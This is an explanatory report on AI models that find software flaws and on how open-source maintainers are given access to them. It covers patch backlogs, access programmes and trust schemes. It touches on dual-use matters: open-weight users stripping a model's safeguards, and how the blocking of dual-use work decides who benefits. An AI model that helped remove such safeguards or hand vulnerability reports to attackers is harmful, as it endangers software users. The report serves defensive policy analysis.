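AI models can do the first step, which is finding flaws. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model. That total includes flaws in the partners' own products as well as in open source software.

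Maintainers who have dealt with every flaw one model found may still have serious flaws that the next model, or an attacker, could find. For example, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a different OpenBSD flaw, 23 years old, that OpenAI's models found later.

Repairs are much slower. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported to open source maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

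| Date | Flaws reported | Known to be patched | Share patched | No known patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between the two dates, but the number without one tripled because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

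Anthropic may have undercounted the fixes somewhat, because maintainers can fix a flaw without telling the company. Some of the reports were also recent, so maintainers may have had little time to act on them. Users may still be exposed to flaws that Anthropic counts as patched, because it counts a flaw once a patch has landed, which can be well before a release reaches them.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counts over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. If only half of the other 23,000 are real and new, maintainers can expect more than 11,000 further reports from this one company.

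In June, Anthropic named checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and in October it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Early access has so far given defenders a long list of flaws, and most of the open source flaws on it have no known patch.

### How long the head start lasts

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. OpenAI caught up sooner on at least one test. In June, about 11 weeks after Mythos Preview launched, it announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber had set a record of 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find vulnerabilities.

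An open-weight model of the same strength would end the defenders' lead, because its users could remove the safeguards and its developer could not check who ran it or take it back. A rival that catches up doesn't end the lead if it also restricts access to its model, as OpenAI did.

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. The head start would then end between December 2026 and June 2027. At the pace of repair since May, most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed by then.

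Such a release would also let maintainers run a strong model on their own machines, as Kroah-Hartman wanted, without applying for access.

In April, defenders had a lead because attackers had no access to Mythos Preview. By August, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which made the underlying model broadly available but blocked work that could be used for attack as well as defence. Defenders' advantage over other users of that model now depends on how well the blocks work and which defenders Anthropic exempts from them.

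### Whom to trust with a model

Glasswing started with 11 outside partners, including the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic added about 150 in June, provided they met its security requirements. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, called the original arrangement "differential access" for a few major technology companies.

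Size is a reasonable first criterion for early access, because a bank or cloud company can confirm findings quickly and protect many users at once. It works less well for open source, where one volunteer may maintain a library that all those companies use. Partners can scan the library themselves, but that gives the volunteer another set of reports, whereas Winser wants maintainers to have a tool they can use on their own terms.

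CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, also had to wait for access to Mythos. In April it had none, although some other agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By July it was using the model on government code, according to Stanciuc's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (2026).

Alpha-Omega's target is 50 times the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, which is too many applicants for any company to get to know personally.

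Winser's answer is a "trust graph" of 10,000 projects, a network in which "we know them and they know us". For example, Alpha-Omega knows the Rust Foundation, whose security engineer knows the owners of important packages. Winser has not explained the mechanism in detail, but one way it might work is that an AI company follows those links to a maintainer it has never heard of.

Winser wants the trust to be mutual, so that maintainers also know whose AI skills they can use. He calls trust and attention the two most important currencies in open source.

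The network would have to deal with impostors. Someone contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression library, for about two years, became a maintainer and planted a backdoor that another developer discovered in 2024. That person might well have been rated as trustworthy in a trust graph. The graph could also leave out honest maintainers who don't belong to a foundation or go to conferences, even though they may have the least help.

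Another approach is to give people a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who receives only a list of flaws or suggested patches cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's Claude Security product works this way for business customers, who may scan code they own.

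Owning a repository is weak evidence that someone maintains an open source project, since anyone may copy the code into a repository of their own. A service that sends out detailed reports on unfixed flaws still has to check that the recipient maintains the project, because an attacker could use the reports too. That check is easier than judging what someone might do with an unrestricted model.

### What the donors have offered

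Anthropic and OpenAI run most of the early access that open source projects have received:

| Programme | What it provides | Who can take part | Published reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April 2026) | Mythos models and up to $100 million in credits | Selected organisations that meet security requirements | About 200 organisations |
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI, June 2026) | Security engineers, patches, tools and credits | Maintainers of important projects, by application | More than 30 projects committed |
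| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic, August 2026) | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help maintainers secure their software | A small number of pilot grants planned |
| OSS Scanner (Anthropic, October 2026) | Free, repeated scans | Established, important projects, by application | 48 projects in an early test |

All four are separate from the March 2026 grant, with one possible overlap. Anthropic announced a $2.5 million donation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF alongside Glasswing, and this may be its share of the grant. Anthropic also gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation and invited individual maintainers to apply for access through a programme called Claude for Open Source.

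Patch the Planet gives each project the most support. An engineer from Trail of Bits agrees on the work with the maintainers, then spends a full week on the project, according to the company. Participants also receive ChatGPT Pro, credits for OpenAI's models and conditional access to OpenAI's security tool. The first group included curl, Go, Python and Sigstore.

Engineers review every finding before a maintainer sees it. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that they filed 51 issues and 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 19 projects in the first week. That is an average of about six per project, not counting flaws still under coordinated disclosure. The engineers also leave behind test suites and threat models, so a project can keep some of the benefit after the week ends.

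Most of the $35 million fund will go through intermediaries rather than directly to maintainers. Anthropic wants the credits to pay for patches to widely used projects, scanning methods that others can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. It named no recipients when it announced the fund, though Alpha-Omega seems a natural applicant.

OSS Scanner is part of the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a wider programme for open source and critical infrastructure that Anthropic launched on 8 October. Alpha-Omega published a post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some open source organisations had asked Anthropic for everything its models found, including unreviewed results. The scanner sends these results directly to maintainers who enrol.

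Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that security testers examined 97 high and critical findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. OpenAI, by contrast, warns that frontier models produce many false positives. The two accounts may not cover the same kind of output, since Anthropic's test included only high and critical findings, while OpenAI was explaining why raw findings need review.

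Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it does not suit the overwhelmed maintainers the March grant was meant to help. The service also usually excludes brand-new projects. Selection depends partly on a project's criticality score, a rating developed by OpenSSF. Alpha-Omega could use the same score to specify which 10,000 projects it means.

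Alpha-Omega can arrange access to these models, as it did with Anthropic's tools for Drupal, but it cannot guarantee that the access will continue. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners while it worked with the US government, according to Cyber Security News. Three days later, BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026) reported that security experts were asking the government to ease its limits on Mythos. Anthropic was offering scans with Mythos 5 by late August.

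During the suspension, a project halfway through a search would have lost its tool while it still had a list of flaws to fix. Donors also decide who qualifies, which models recipients may use and how long the credits last. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised access again, into three tiers for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### Guides, talks and courses

OpenSSF offers *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, its guide with CNCF, as a free download and advertises it across its website. Alpha-Omega's most practical contribution is a guide for maintainers who receive their first private report through GitHub. Ulises Gascón, the Node.js engineer whose job Alpha-Omega funded, released it in October.

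Gascón wrote the guide because he kept answering the same questions. The OpenJS Foundation's office for assigning CVEs had gone from three CVEs in 2025 to almost 150 by the time he described the guide for Alpha-Omega. He found that new maintainers got stuck on what to do next while a reporter was waiting for an answer, and rarely on the code.

The guide has a one-page summary for the first five minutes and ten short chapters that follow a report from arrival to publication. It tells maintainers they may refuse a report if they explain why. Many of the reports the Lodash team closes include a demonstration that runs.

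It also warns about problems with GitHub's system. A maintainer builds the fix in a temporary private copy of the project, where the usual automatic tests do not run. When the maintainer publishes the advisory, GitHub deletes that copy along with its review comments and any alternative fixes. GitHub, one of the grant's donors, could remove these obstacles for everyone, which would help more maintainers than a warning that only some will read.

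Most of this advice covers what to do after someone has found a flaw. It is valuable, but a maintainer could follow all of it and still be unable to run an AI scanner or judge its output, which the third target requires.

Alpha-Omega has also held talks. At the United Nations' Open Source Week in June, Swillus and Seth Larson led a session on the large number of vulnerability reports produced with AI. The week draws more than a thousand people. If a thousand maintainers had attended the session, they would have been 1% of the 100,000.

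Intensive courses reach fewer people but give them practice. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a session of its Secure Open Source Fund that included AI-assisted work on the maintainers' own projects. The fund put more than $500,000 into the 50 projects.

None of these programmes has shown how many maintainers can use AI tools well. Even course enrolment figures can include people who never finish the course or who stop using the tools afterwards.

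Alpha-Omega could test the skill directly with a small sample. Testing 200 maintainers would give better evidence about the third target than counting 100,000 downloads. Alpha-Omega could give them a scanner and code with known flaws, then record which findings they accept or reject and whether their fixes work. Testing them again six months later, and asking what they had used on their own projects, would show whether the training lasted.
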